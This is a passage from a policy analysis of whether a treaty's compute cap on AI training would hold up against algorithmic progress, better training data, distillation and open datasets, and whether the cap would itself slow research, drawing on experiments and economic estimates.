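The evidence that the Transformer's advantage grows comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, whose lead author is Gundlach. His team tried to reproduce the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They began with ablations, in which they replaced one component of a model at a time and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss.

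On a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, the largest compute saving from any single change was 1.87-fold, from a better way of keeping the numbers inside the network in a stable range. A better procedure for adjusting the parameters saved 1.67-fold, and a better way of representing word order saved 1.44-fold. Different schedules for how quickly the model learns changed the result by less than 5 percent.

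The savings also overlap. Multiplying the separate gains, including the gain from replacing the LSTM, gives 21.7-fold, but the complete modern model was only 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM. Adding published estimates for improvements the team did not test, such as better data, would raise the total to about 76-fold, which still leaves most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

The team then trained both designs at a range of sizes. The Transformer's loss above the unavoidable minimum, here about 1.9, falls in proportion to C^−0.093, where C is training compute. The LSTM's falls more slowly, in proportion to C^−0.067. If a developer gives an LSTM ten times as much compute, a Transformer needs about five times as much to match the improvement. The Transformer's advantage therefore nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute. It was 7.9-fold at a high loss and 29-fold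 at a lower one. Extrapolating to about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for notable models in 2023, gives an advantage of 352-fold.

The other gain that grows with scale comes from the Chinchilla rule for dividing compute between model size and data. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published an earlier rule in 2020 that put most additional compute into larger models. With 10²⁰ FLOP, their rule gives a model with 1.4 billion parameters trained on 12 billion tokens, or about 8 tokens per parameter. With 10²⁴ FLOP, it gives 1.2 trillion parameters and 140 billion tokens, or about 0.12 tokens per parameter. The Chinchilla rule increases model size and data at about the same rate, so the two rules diverge as compute grows. According to the paper's formula, switching to the Chinchilla rule reduces the compute needed by a factor of about 1.2 at 10²⁰ FLOP, 3.4 at 10²² and 18 at 10²⁴.

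These savings assume that developers followed the older rule, but the paper says it is unclear whether they did. Gopher's developers seem not to have. At Gopher's compute, the rule would have called for a model about two and a half times as large, trained on less than half as much text.

These two changes, combined with a 2.6-fold gain from improvements that help equally at every scale, give a total gain of 3,360-fold between 2012 and 2023, or 2.1-fold a year. For models trained with only 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total is about 20-fold, or 1.3-fold a year. That is slower than the improvement in computer chips, which the paper puts at 32-fold per decade, or about 1.4-fold a year.

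The measurements are more convincing than the extrapolation. The largest Transformer had 29 million parameters, and the LSTM runs stayed below 10¹⁷ FLOP, about 100,000 times less than the budgets to which the paper extrapolates. Changing the difference between the two exponents by 25 percent puts the total anywhere between 485-fold and about 36,000-fold. The paper also covers progress only up to 2023. Ho notes in his review that models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute. He thinks better data is probably a better explanation than gains from scale, and a 2026 experiment by Patel and Han also points to data as the explanation for pre-training.

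### Would a cap slow its own erosion?

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggests that much of the measured progress depended on larger training runs. If so, a cap that kept all runs small should weaken more slowly than the headline rates imply. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) estimates the effect, using larger totals from an earlier version of that paper. With the actual growth in compute from 2017 to 2025, algorithmic efficiency doubled about every 7 months, or grew 3.5-fold per year. Had developers stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, it would have doubled about every 13 months, or grown 1.9-fold per year.

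Even the slower rate depends on the years chosen. Forethought and Gundlach both start from a total gain of 155-fold at 10¹⁸ FLOP, but Forethought spreads it over eight years and Gundlach over the eleven years from 2012 to 2023, which gives Gundlach a rate of 1.6-fold a year.

Most of that 155-fold gain came from the Transformer, which developers already use, and only improvements on current methods can weaken a limit passed now. The measured gain also depends on the baseline. In one example from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a series of ever larger models gains 63 percent a year in efficiency compared with LSTMs but nothing compared with ordinary Transformers. On this reasoning, a cap could remain effective for longer than even the 1.6-fold rate implies. Forethought concludes that the draft treaty's assumption of threefold progress a year probably understates how well the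 cap would work and therefore overstates the need to restrict research on algorithms.

There is reason to doubt that a cap would slow erosion this much. The proposed limits, 10²⁴ or 10²⁵ FLOP, are a million or more times the scale in Forethought's calculation. A developer at such a limit keeps all the advantages that current methods have at that size, and smaller developers can still grow until they reach it, so the cap removes only the additional gains from scaling further.

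Progress at a fixed scale of 10²⁴ FLOP could also be faster than it was at 10¹⁸. Forethought suggests that each scale may have its own possible improvements, which researchers can find only once they have enough compute to notice them. Researchers have had much less time to explore the larger scales. Gundlach's team assumed that "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of the model for each token, reduces the compute needed twofold at every scale. Two studies that Forethought cites estimate larger reductions, 7-fold at 10²² FLOP and 20-fold at 10²⁰. The studies disagree about the size of the gain, but both find that it grows with compute.

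Other improvements work better in small runs. Forethought cites a study in which filtering out poor training data helped at low compute but hurt at very high compute. The speedrun's gains were also slightly larger for smaller models. A cap would not affect improvements like these.

How much a limit slows catch-up also depends on whether anyone may exceed it. The EU's reporting threshold lets companies keep training larger models, which others can distill into models below the threshold. A worldwide cap should slow catch-up more because it would stop the supply of new, stronger models to learn from, though existing ones would remain useful. No one has yet estimated algorithmic progress under such a cap, which would also restrict new research to smaller experiments.

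### Three years at each rate

The table applies each rate to a model that takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train today. Sixteen H100s would need about twenty years to train it, by the arithmetic given earlier. The last column shows how long the requirement would take to fall to 10²⁴ FLOP, the draft treaty's cap.

| Yearly gain | Compute needed after three years | Time on sixteen H100s | Time until 10²⁴ FLOP is enough |
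|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 5 years | 4.9 years |
| 3-fold | 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP | 9 months | 2.1 years |
| 6-fold | 4.6 × 10²² FLOP | 5 weeks | 15 months |
| 16-fold | 2.4 × 10²¹ FLOP | 2 days | 10 months |
| 60-fold | 4.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | 50 minutes | 7 months |

If algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year, then within three years a hidden cluster of the size the draft treaty allows could train a model that now requires a large data center. At 1.6-fold a year, the same cluster would need five years.

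The last two rows are extrapolations, not forecasts. For the more capable half of Scher's models, the lines cover less than nine months of data, and the table extends them to three years. The 60-fold rate is about four times the 16-fold rate, but compounding over three years makes the results differ by a factor of more than 50.

Some of the gains behind these rates also cannot simply be repeated. A developer gets a large improvement when it first trains models to reason or first uses distillation, but another improvement of that size requires a better version of the method or a stronger model to learn from.

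A comparison with GPT-2 shows how extreme the projections are. Training GPT-2 took about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, according to an estimate Gundlach quotes from Epoch's database. If algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed 16-fold a year, developers in three years could use about that much to match a model that now takes 10²⁵ FLOP. At 60-fold a year, they would need about a fortieth of GPT-2's compute. This may be possible, since nobody knows the minimum compute for a given capability, but the data behind the estimates include no model that capable trained with so little compute.

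Scher's own forecast covers only one year. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model that took an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, scored about 66 on his index in September 2025. He predicted that by September 2026 a model trained with about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP would reach 65, with an 80 percent interval from 1.9 × 10²² to 1.9 × 10²⁴. Shah's prediction was similar, at 3 × 10²³. If the yearly gains at the two ends of Scher's interval continued for three years, the total gain would be between 8-fold and 8-million-fold.

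## Can better data make up for missing compute?

Better data can replace some compute, and in small training runs it has saved more compute than better algorithms have. Most published estimates of algorithmic progress combine the gains from both. Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han (2026) separated them experimentally in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*.

### An experiment that separates data from algorithms

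For each year from 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han chose one public model recipe (a model's design and training procedure) and one public dataset. The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an openly documented research model. The datasets range from OpenWebText to Ultra-FineWeb. OpenWebText contains about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Ultra-FineWeb is a crawl of the whole web, filtered to keep pages that a classifier predicts will improve a model.

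Patel and Han trained all 49 combinations of recipe and dataset at about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, and used runs from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP to measure how benchmark scores rise with compute. Sixteen H100s could finish the largest run in about ten minutes, by the arithmetic given earlier. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions, because prediction error isn't comparable between models trained on different text. They then calculated how much less compute a newer dataset or recipe needed to match an older one's score.

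At 10¹⁹ FLOP, switching from 2019 to 2025 data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and switching from the 2019 to the 2025 recipe cut it by a factor of 3.7. Patel and Han consider the two gains mostly independent because fixed effects for each dataset and each recipe, added together, explain 88 percent of the variation in scores. However, the compute savings don't simply multiply. Patel and Han's estimate of the combined gain, 1.57-fold a year, compounds to about 15-fold over six years, while multiplying 12.0 by 3.7 gives 44-fold.

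Patel and Han doubt that the result carries over to large models. Poor text does more harm to a small model because it has little capacity. A large model may gain more from a bigger, dirtier dataset than from a small, clean one repeated dozens of times. They also think compute savings understate what model research achieved, since much of it went into keeping very large training runs stable. Without that work, developers could not have used the extra compute. Their largest run used 100,000 times less compute than the draft treaty's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, so the 12-fold figure is weak evidence about what better data would save at that scale.

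The choice of test matters too. Models trained on the Pile, whose 22 sources include patents, legal opinions and medical papers, did worse than models trained on the much smaller OpenWebText. Patel and Han suspect that such text helps little with everyday multiple-choice questions in English. A benchmark on law or programming might have ranked the datasets differently.

Beren Millidge had already argued for a similar conclusion in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*. He reasons that a model of GPT-4's size trained on GPT-3's dataset would do substantially worse than GPT-4 on every benchmark. Because nobody has released such a model, he argues, outsiders credit scale or algorithms with gains that came from data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls his the best argument for this position and adds as evidence that Surge AI, which sells training data to AI companies,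 had reached more than $1 billion in revenue. This spending shows that companies value better data, but not how much compute the data saves.

An online post sharing Millidge's essay cited *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* as support. The version of the paper quoted in that discussion accounted for 6,930-fold of the 22,000-fold gain, about twice as much as the version described earlier. Alex Fogelson, a co-author of the paper, replied that the team does not attribute the remaining factor of about three to data, and the person who had shared the essay agreed to correct the post. Fogelson also pointed out that the paper measures how well models predict text, which has no simple relation to how well they perform tasks. Millidge could therefore be right about benchmarks even if data explains little of the gain that Gundlach's team studied.

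### Filtering

The simplest way to improve a dataset is to discard the worst of it. Raw web data includes spam, menus and duplicates, and training on a token of spam takes as much compute as training on a token of a textbook.

*The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) used a large language model to rate 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. It then trained a small classifier on most of those ratings, ran it over 15 trillion tokens of web text, and kept the 1.3 trillion that scored 3 or higher. A model with 1.7 billion parameters trained on this subset, FineWeb-Edu, reached 33.6 percent on MMLU, a broad four-choice exam, after 38 billion tokens. A model of the same size trained on the next-best open dataset needed 300 billion tokens to match that score. For a model of fixed size, compute rises in proportion to tokens, so filtering cut the training compute needed about eightfold. But both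 models were still weak, since guessing would score 25 percent.

Running the classifier took 6,000 H100 hours. At typical training speeds for models of this size, filtering saved only about 2,000 to 3,000 hours in that one small run. Filtering saves more compute than it uses when a developer trains a larger model or when many developers reuse the filtered data.

In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) set up DCLM, a controlled contest in filtering training data. Participants select text from a pool of 240 trillion tokens, and everyone trains with the same recipe, so differences in the results come from the data. In the organizers' own trials with a 7-billion-parameter model, the MMLU score ranged from 35 to 44 percent when only the details of the filter changed. A simple classifier based on pairs of neighboring words did best. Human judgments of quality were of limited use for picking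 good training text.

DataComp-LM reports that a 7-billion-parameter model trained on its final dataset performs about as well as Meta's Llama 3 8B across 53 tasks, with 6.6 times less compute. Better data probably explains only part of that difference. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter, while the best performance for a given amount of compute comes at about 20. The difference in compute would have been smaller if the comparison model had been trained closer to that ratio.

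The contest also offers some evidence against Patel and Han's worry about scale. Across ten methods of selecting data, the ranking in small runs closely predicted the ranking in runs of about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, 600 times the compute of Patel and Han's largest run. But the size of the saving could change with scale even if the ranking doesn't, and these runs are still far below any legal threshold.

### Rewriting text with a model

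Developers also use language models to rewrite web pages as clearer prose or as questions and answers, which is one way to make synthetic data (text generated by a model). Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than a thousand models with up to 3 billion parameters to find out when this helps. With larger amounts of training data, models trained on one-third rewritten text and two-thirds ordinary web text reached the same loss five to ten times faster than models trained on web text alone. Training on rewritten text alone was no faster than training on web text, and training on invented textbook chapters alone was worse.

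This large saving is measured against a weak baseline, unfiltered web text. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) used a stronger baseline, the filtered DCLM dataset. They trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens each and averaged their scores on twelve benchmarks. Models trained on DCLM scored 13.77. Of eight established ways of rewriting text, only turning it into varied questions and answers clearly beat DCLM, with a score of 14.58. Turning pages into mathematical word problems with worked solutions scored higher still, at 15.31. Filtering alone evidently provides much of the benefit of rewriting raw web text, but some rewriting formats add to it.

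Rewriting takes compute as well. Kang and colleagues used a model with 7 billion parameters to rewrite text. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, or 14 billion FLOP for this model, while training a 1-billion-parameter model on that token takes only 6 billion. If a developer had to rewrite the text for a single small model, the rewriting would cancel half of the saving or more. For a model with 100 billion parameters, the compute used for rewriting would be negligible, since training takes 600 billion FLOP per token. Niklaus and colleagues also found that a rewriting model with 1 billion parameters works about as well as one with 27 billion, so the text can be produced with less compute.

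However, the larger models that could most easily absorb this cost may gain the least from synthetic text. When Kang and colleagues increased model size while holding the amount of data fixed, synthetic text became comparatively less useful. They tested no model above 3 billion parameters, so the value of synthetic text in training runs near 10²⁴ FLOP is uncertain.

Patel and Han did not test synthetic data but call it a crucial open question, because most of the datasets they compared are selections from the same web crawl, and developers will eventually run out of ways to improve a selection from a fixed crawl. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) addresses part of this question by rewriting each document in a small collection several times. Its experiments estimate the best result possible with unlimited training compute, so they don't measure how much rewriting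 could help under a compute cap.

### Distillation

Distillation saves compute because a smaller model can learn how to approach a hard problem from a stronger model's worked solution, instead of through long trial and error.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines the smaller models that DeepSeek distilled from its reasoning model R1. R1 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and scores 71.5 percent on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. A distilled model with 32 billion parameters scores 62.1 percent, one with 7 billion scores 49.1, and one with 1.5 billion scores 33.8. Scores on school-level competition mathematics fall further, from 79.8 percent for R1 to 28.9 for the smallest model.

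The distillation used about 4 billion tokens. By the formula C = 6ND, training the 32-billion-parameter model on them takes roughly 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than a tenth of the level at which the draft treaty's controls begin. But two much larger training runs have to come first, the smaller model's own pre-training and the training of R1, which took an estimated 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Anson Ho concludes, from evidence he calls patchy, that distillation probably shrinks the gap between companies and rivals with ten times their compute severalfold, but doesn't close it. Distillation can save enormous amounts of compute on single benchmarks, but Ho gives more weight to results from broad sets of tests. Olmo 3, a research model whose training included distillation, outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Ho treats this as an upper limit on the savings from distillation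 because other improvements contributed. People comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to the smaller GPT-5-mini only about 56 percent of the time, but GPT-5-mini is considerably worse on some benchmarks, especially those that require recalling facts.

By April 2026, Anthropic had accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of training on the outputs of its Claude models. It alleged that MiniMax had at least 10 million exchanges with Claude. If each exchange were about 10,000 tokens long, the total would be 100 billion tokens, about 25 times as many as the distillation from R1 used. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher whom Ho cites, thinks this amount of data could meaningfully improve a model's post-training.

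American policy towards these companies works mainly through hardware. The chip export rule of November 2026 restricts the advanced chips they can rent abroad, but it doesn't cover the text users get from American models. Ho notes that leading companies could respond on their own by keeping their strongest models for themselves or for selected customers. That would limit distillation but also deny everyone else access to those models.

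### What open datasets do to a compute limit

Open data, meaning training datasets that anyone may download and use, have improved quickly since FineWeb and DCLM. One comparison used the same compute to train three 8-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens each. The model trained on FineWeb-Edu scored 42.9 percent on MMLU, and the one trained on DCLM scored 53.4 percent. The one trained on Nvidia's *Nemotron-CC* (2024), which combines several classifiers with rewritten text, scored 5.6 points higher than the DCLM model.

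| Open dataset | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu (2024) | Next-best open dataset | Same MMLU score with about 8 times fewer tokens |
| DCLM (2024) | Meta's Llama 3 8B | Similar performance on 53 tasks with 6.6 times less compute |
| Nemotron-CC (2024), high-quality part | DCLM | 5.6 points higher on MMLU with the same compute |
| FinePhrase (2026) | Earlier synthetic datasets | Higher scores, and up to 30 times cheaper to generate |

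*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes more than 2.5 trillion tokens that Nvidia has added to its collection, most of them rewritten from web pages of medium to high quality. Niklaus and colleagues used their best formats to build FinePhrase, which has 486 billion tokens, and published it with the prompts and software.

The publisher of a dataset filters and rewrites the text once, and later users don't have to repeat that work. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes a model with 13.7 percent of its training mix drawn from Nvidia's web dataset. Much of its programming data also came from Nvidia. Open datasets also let outsiders study how training data shapes a model. Li and colleagues point out that companies rarely disclose their training data, even for models whose parameters they publish.

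A developer trying to get the most out of a compute limit can use the same datasets. Suppose a new open dataset cut the compute needed for a given level of performance to a third at the scale of the draft treaty's cap, 10²⁴ FLOP. A developer could then stay within the cap and match a model that used to take 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about what DeepSeek-V3 needed. Withdrawing the dataset afterwards would do little good, because copies would remain in use.

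Open data probably does more to increase the number of developers who can reach a given capability than to raise the highest capability possible under a compute limit. Meta and Microsoft had already used educational filtering for their private datasets before FineWeb-Edu made a version public. An open dataset may add little for companies like these, but it can give a university or small company the results of years of work that it could not fund itself. Open data is therefore a greater concern for a regulator worried about how many groups can build a moderately dangerous model than for one worried about the single most capable model.

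Developers also already use the methods behind the gains in the table, including FineWeb and DCLM, so only further improvements would weaken a limit set now. Patel and Han see a risk that improvements from curation will run out along with the supply of new web text. But they also report an observation by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, that automated systems could do much of this work, since it often consists of trying a selection of data and measuring the result. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* adds that software progress means reaching the same capability with less data as well as less compute, so it doesn't depend on a growing supply of text.

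### Restricting data instead

If data can replace compute, a government might limit data as well as compute, or instead of it. The most likely tools already exist for other reasons. Copyright law could require developers to license the works they train on, and consent rules could exclude from training any work whose author hasn't agreed.

The case for such rules is mainly about fairness to authors. A post on Copyhype, a site that defends copyright, argues that nobody disputes the right of engineers, chip makers or power companies to charge AI developers for what they supply, and that authors should likewise be free to negotiate over the use of their work because it is also a valuable input. Many artists also demand payment and consent.

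The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) objects that compulsory licensing could make research on large collections of text prohibitively expensive or impossible. In the United States, such research has relied for a decade on fair use, the doctrine that allows some uses of copyrighted work without permission. EFF also cites studies that found more of this research in countries whose copyright law protects it. Those studies show an association, which could also reflect differences in how much countries spend on research.

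Licensing would be especially difficult for open datasets because of their size. The DCLM pool contains 200 billion documents. Even at one cent each, licensing them would cost $2 billion, not counting the work of finding the owners. A large company could buy a few big collections for its own use, but the publisher of an open dataset would need permission to redistribute every document to anyone. A strict licensing rule could therefore leave the richest developers with good data and remove the free alternative.

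A compute threshold exempts small projects by design, whereas a data-licensing rule applies equally to a student training a tiny model and a company building the largest one. Restricting data is therefore a poorly targeted way to slow the most capable systems.

Matthew Barnett (2022) makes a broader objection in *Slightly against aligning with neo-luddites*, a post addressed to people who supported restrictions on training data because they hoped to slow AI down. He argues that limiting one input affects what kind of AI developers build as well as how soon, because progress in the other inputs continues. Restricting data would therefore lead to different systems than restricting compute. If developers could train only on works in the public domain, he suggests, talking to the result might feel like talking to somebody from more than 95 years ago. Developers might also lack text that would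 help them make AI systems behave as intended (alignment). Once a government had built its rules around data, switching to better regulation could be difficult.

Filtering experiments support the premise that data shapes a model. FineWeb-Edu has a larger share of history and teaching material than the collection it was filtered from, and a smaller share of business and entertainment. Models trained on it are better at predicting encyclopedia articles and academic papers, while models trained on the unfiltered collection are generally better at predicting social media and broad web text.

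Barnett's conclusion about safety is less secure. Quintin Pope agreed with him in the comments, arguing that AI systems learn human values by imitating what people write, so a narrower range of writers would mean a narrower range of values. Other commenters replied that strong limits on data would most clearly slow AI down, and that their effect on alignment was speculative. One doubted that the most useful alignment data, such as people's ratings of a model's answers, was public. Another asked for a concrete case in which a data restriction would slow alignment research more than it slowed the development of dangerous capabilities, a comparison on which Barnett's argument depends.

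If Barnett is right that a model's training data determines what it knows, developers can limit data selectively by leaving out the material they least want it to learn. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tests this on models with 6.9 billion parameters and finds that filtering data before training can give an open-weight model safeguards that are hard to remove later. A compute limit can't single out such material, because it counts the operations in a training run regardless of what the text is about. The researchers used about 500 billion tokens from DCLM and a compute contract worth $476,000, so their safety work depended on open data. But filtering protects only the models whose developers adopt it, and anyone with the unfiltered dataset and enough compute can still train on all of it.

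## Would limiting compute also slow algorithmic progress?

Researchers usually have to run a new algorithm on chips to find out whether it works. A cap on compute could therefore slow the algorithmic progress that would otherwise make the cap less effective. It could also speed up that progress if researchers who are short of compute work harder to use it efficiently. Most past innovations took so little compute to develop that only a very tight cap would have blocked many of them, but newer ones take far more.

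Limiting compute could slow algorithmic progress because AI companies need chips to test new ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10 percent to the final training runs of its models. It also cites estimates of similar ratios for Chinese companies. A company with fewer chips could test fewer ideas, and it would have to test them on smaller models, where some improvements don't show up.

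Limiting compute could instead speed up algorithmic progress by changing incentives. A company with plenty of chips can often solve a problem by using more of them. Under a cap it can't, so it has more reason to invest in better methods. Researchers might also run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones sooner and look for methods that suit small models. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, calls this "constraints breeding creativity" and lists it as a possible unintended effect of export controls that still needs study.

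Both effects could occur at once, with researchers running fewer experiments but putting more thought into each one. Which effect is larger depends on how much compute new methods need.

### How much compute past innovations took

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* is the first attempt to measure this. Its author, Peter Barnett, works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which also produced the draft treaty. He listed 36 pre-training innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 or in DeepSeek-V3. They range from the Transformer to methods for dividing a training run among thousands of chips.

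For each innovation, Barnett used the original publication to add up the compute for every model its researchers had trained, including those trained only for comparison. He also recorded the total speed of their hardware. The Transformer's inventors used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. By the arithmetic given earlier, sixteen H100s could repeat all their experiments in about 40 minutes.

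Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of operations to develop. Most of these do the same mathematics more efficiently, so researchers can check the result without training a whole model, though they may still need many chips for a short time. The inventors of ZeRO, a way of dividing a model's memory needs among chips, used hardware about as fast as 50 H100s. A limit on hardware could therefore have stopped them, even though a limit on operations would not have.

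Among the other innovations, the compute used grew 2.53-fold a year (95 percent confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38), and the speed of the hardware grew 2.14-fold a year. Chips' performance per dollar grew only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers were also spending more on experiments.

Barnett then asked how many of the innovations researchers could have developed under a cap on either the operations an organization may use in a given period or the hardware it may own. A cap at GPT-2's training compute would still have allowed about half of them, and so would a cap at the speed of eight H100s. He concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival countries.

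The result looks different for recent innovations. The table, based on the figures in Barnett's appendix, shows how many innovations took less compute than each limit.

| Limit on total operations | All 36 innovations | The 8 from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10²¹ FLOP (about GPT-2) | 21 | 0 |
| 10²² FLOP | 24 | 1 |
| 10²³ FLOP | 29 | 3 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 36 | 8 |

A cap at GPT-2's level would have allowed most of the older innovations but none of those from 2024. The draft treaty's ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would not have blocked any of the 36 innovations, although some of the experiments would have needed inspectors' approval. The treaty's separate restrictions on algorithm research could have had a larger effect.

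Barnett projects that if the trends continue to 2028, the median innovation that takes a meaningful number of operations will require about 10²⁴ FLOP, and the median hardware will be about as fast as 1,000 H100s. Caps at those levels might then slow progress, although they would be 10 to 100 times lower than what developers used to train frontier models in 2025.

These figures show how much compute researchers used, which may be more than they needed. With less compute, they could have trained smaller models or run their chips for longer. Barnett therefore thinks his method overstates the effect of a cap.

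Other gaps in the data have the opposite effect. Publications rarely report failed experiments, and many leave out later tests at larger scale. The catalog lists 1.05 × 10²³ FLOP for the Chinchilla scaling laws, but training the Chinchilla model itself took about 5.9 × 10²³ by the formula C = 6ND. The study also does not cover post-training or the unpublished methods of closed laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which often work at the largest scales.

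The result for hardware is weaker than the one for operations. Barnett found hardware figures for only 23 innovations, 14 of which would have fit within the eight-H100 limit. Ten of the twelve innovations that took more than 10²² FLOP have no hardware figure. If their developers used large clusters, as seems likely, a hardware cap would have blocked more innovations than the study suggests.

A simple count also gives every innovation the same weight, whether it greatly or only slightly reduced the compute needed for training. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) separates methods that help mainly in large training runs, such as the Transformer, from methods that help at every scale, such as FlashAttention, a faster way to carry out a central step of the Transformer, and rotary position embeddings, which represent word order. FlashAttention and rotary embeddings each took less than 10²¹ FLOP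 to develop, so researchers could have invented and benefited from them even under a tight compute cap. The Transformer took even less compute to develop, but researchers would have lost much of its benefit under a tight cap.

### Can more researchers make up for fewer experiments?

Economists approach the same problem by asking whether researchers and compute are substitutes in AI research. If they are, a company with fewer chips could hire more people to design better experiments and choose among ideas more carefully. If they are complements, the added researchers would soon lack the compute to test their ideas.

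Suppose a laboratory spends equally on researchers and research compute, and a cap cuts its compute by 90%. If the elasticity of substitution between the two is 2.58, the standard formula implies that the laboratory would lose about half its research output and could recover it by employing 2.5 times as many researchers. If the elasticity is zero, output would fall to a tenth of its original level, and hiring more researchers would not raise it.

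Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate this elasticity. They wanted to know whether AI systems that do AI research could rapidly improve themselves with a fixed supply of chips. Since nobody has a good measure of research output, they looked at what companies buy. Compute has become much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and the size of a company's response to that change indicates how easily one can replace the other:

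ln(K/H) = σ ln(w/r) + constant

K is research compute, H is the number of employees, w is the wage, r is the price of compute, and σ is the elasticity. If wages double relative to the price of compute and companies respond by using six times as much compute per employee, σ is about 2.6.

Whitfill and Wu applied this to 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their estimate was 2.58, which means that compute and researchers are strong substitutes.

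Whitfill and Wu then tried a different assumption, that research depends on how many experiments a company can run near the scale of its largest models. Each experiment takes more compute as those models grow, so they replaced research compute in the production formula with research compute divided by training compute. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of about zero would make researchers and large experiments near-perfect complements.

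The data are too weak to settle which estimate is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds the number of large experiments constant, and they acknowledge that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The Epoch estimate cited earlier suggests that OpenAI's experiments used nine times as much compute as its final training runs that year, though the two sources may define research differently. A constant error in the assumed ratio would not change the elasticity, but it could change if the true ratio shifted over time.

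The estimate of 2.58 has problems too. Accounting for the size of training runs changed the result completely, which should not have happened if raw compute were the right measure. Calculating compute prices differently also lowers the estimate to 0.89, which is just low enough for the inputs to be complements.

If large experiments are essential to algorithmic progress, the type of cap matters. A limit on the number of chips would reduce how many experiments a company could run. A limit on the size of each training run would also stop the largest models from growing, so experiments near their scale would not keep needing more compute. A company with plenty of chips could then run many experiments just below the limit and improve the methods that are most useful at that scale.

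Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, describe the earlier estimates as inconclusive. They propose that AI companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of compute and staff, then compare their progress. It would be cheaper to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If doubling either one alone would help little but doubling both would help a lot, compute and researchers are complements.

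The older data is also less useful now that AI systems do some of the research. Whitfill and Wu assumed that these systems did none of it before 2025. By July 2026, OpenAI was reporting that the share of its research compute used to run its own coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Those models need chips, so a hardware cap would now reduce some of the research labor as well as the experiments.

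In an appendix, the same team explains how scarce compute could redirect research. They begin with an extreme example in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. A developer with fixed compute can increase capability through better algorithms only until A reaches T.

Past progress partly resembles this example, because some of the largest gains grew with the size of the training run. But companies were building ever larger models, which may have led researchers to find methods that work best in large runs. Under a lasting limit, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that improve small runs, as some university laboratories already do. If enough such methods exist, progress could continue under the limit, but nobody has measured how many there are.

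Two members of METR, an organization that measures AI capabilities, say in a research note (2026) that the evidence for any of the suggested bottlenecks, including experiments, is not overwhelming. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a more recent economic model, says only that experimental compute could be a strong complement to research labor, and leaves a full account of compute's roles to later work.

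### DeepSeek and the chip export controls

American export controls offer something closer to a real-world test, because they restricted Chinese companies' access to chips while American companies kept theirs. The best-known case is DeepSeek, which in December 2024 described training its V3 model on H800s, chips that Nvidia made for the Chinese market to comply with the controls. The final training run took 2.788 million chip-hours, or about $5.6 million at $2 an hour. In congressional testimony, Gregory C. Allen pointed out that these figures leave out the hundreds of experiments DeepSeek ran beforehand.

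DeepSeek had developed its own version of mixture of experts and a design that reduces the memory a model needs for earlier parts of a text. It also did much of its arithmetic with numbers stored in fewer bits, which chips process faster. Other Chinese companies worked on efficiency too. According to the Internet Governance Project (2025), Tencent used similar techniques to train its Hunyuan-Large model entirely on H20s, another chip that complied with the controls.

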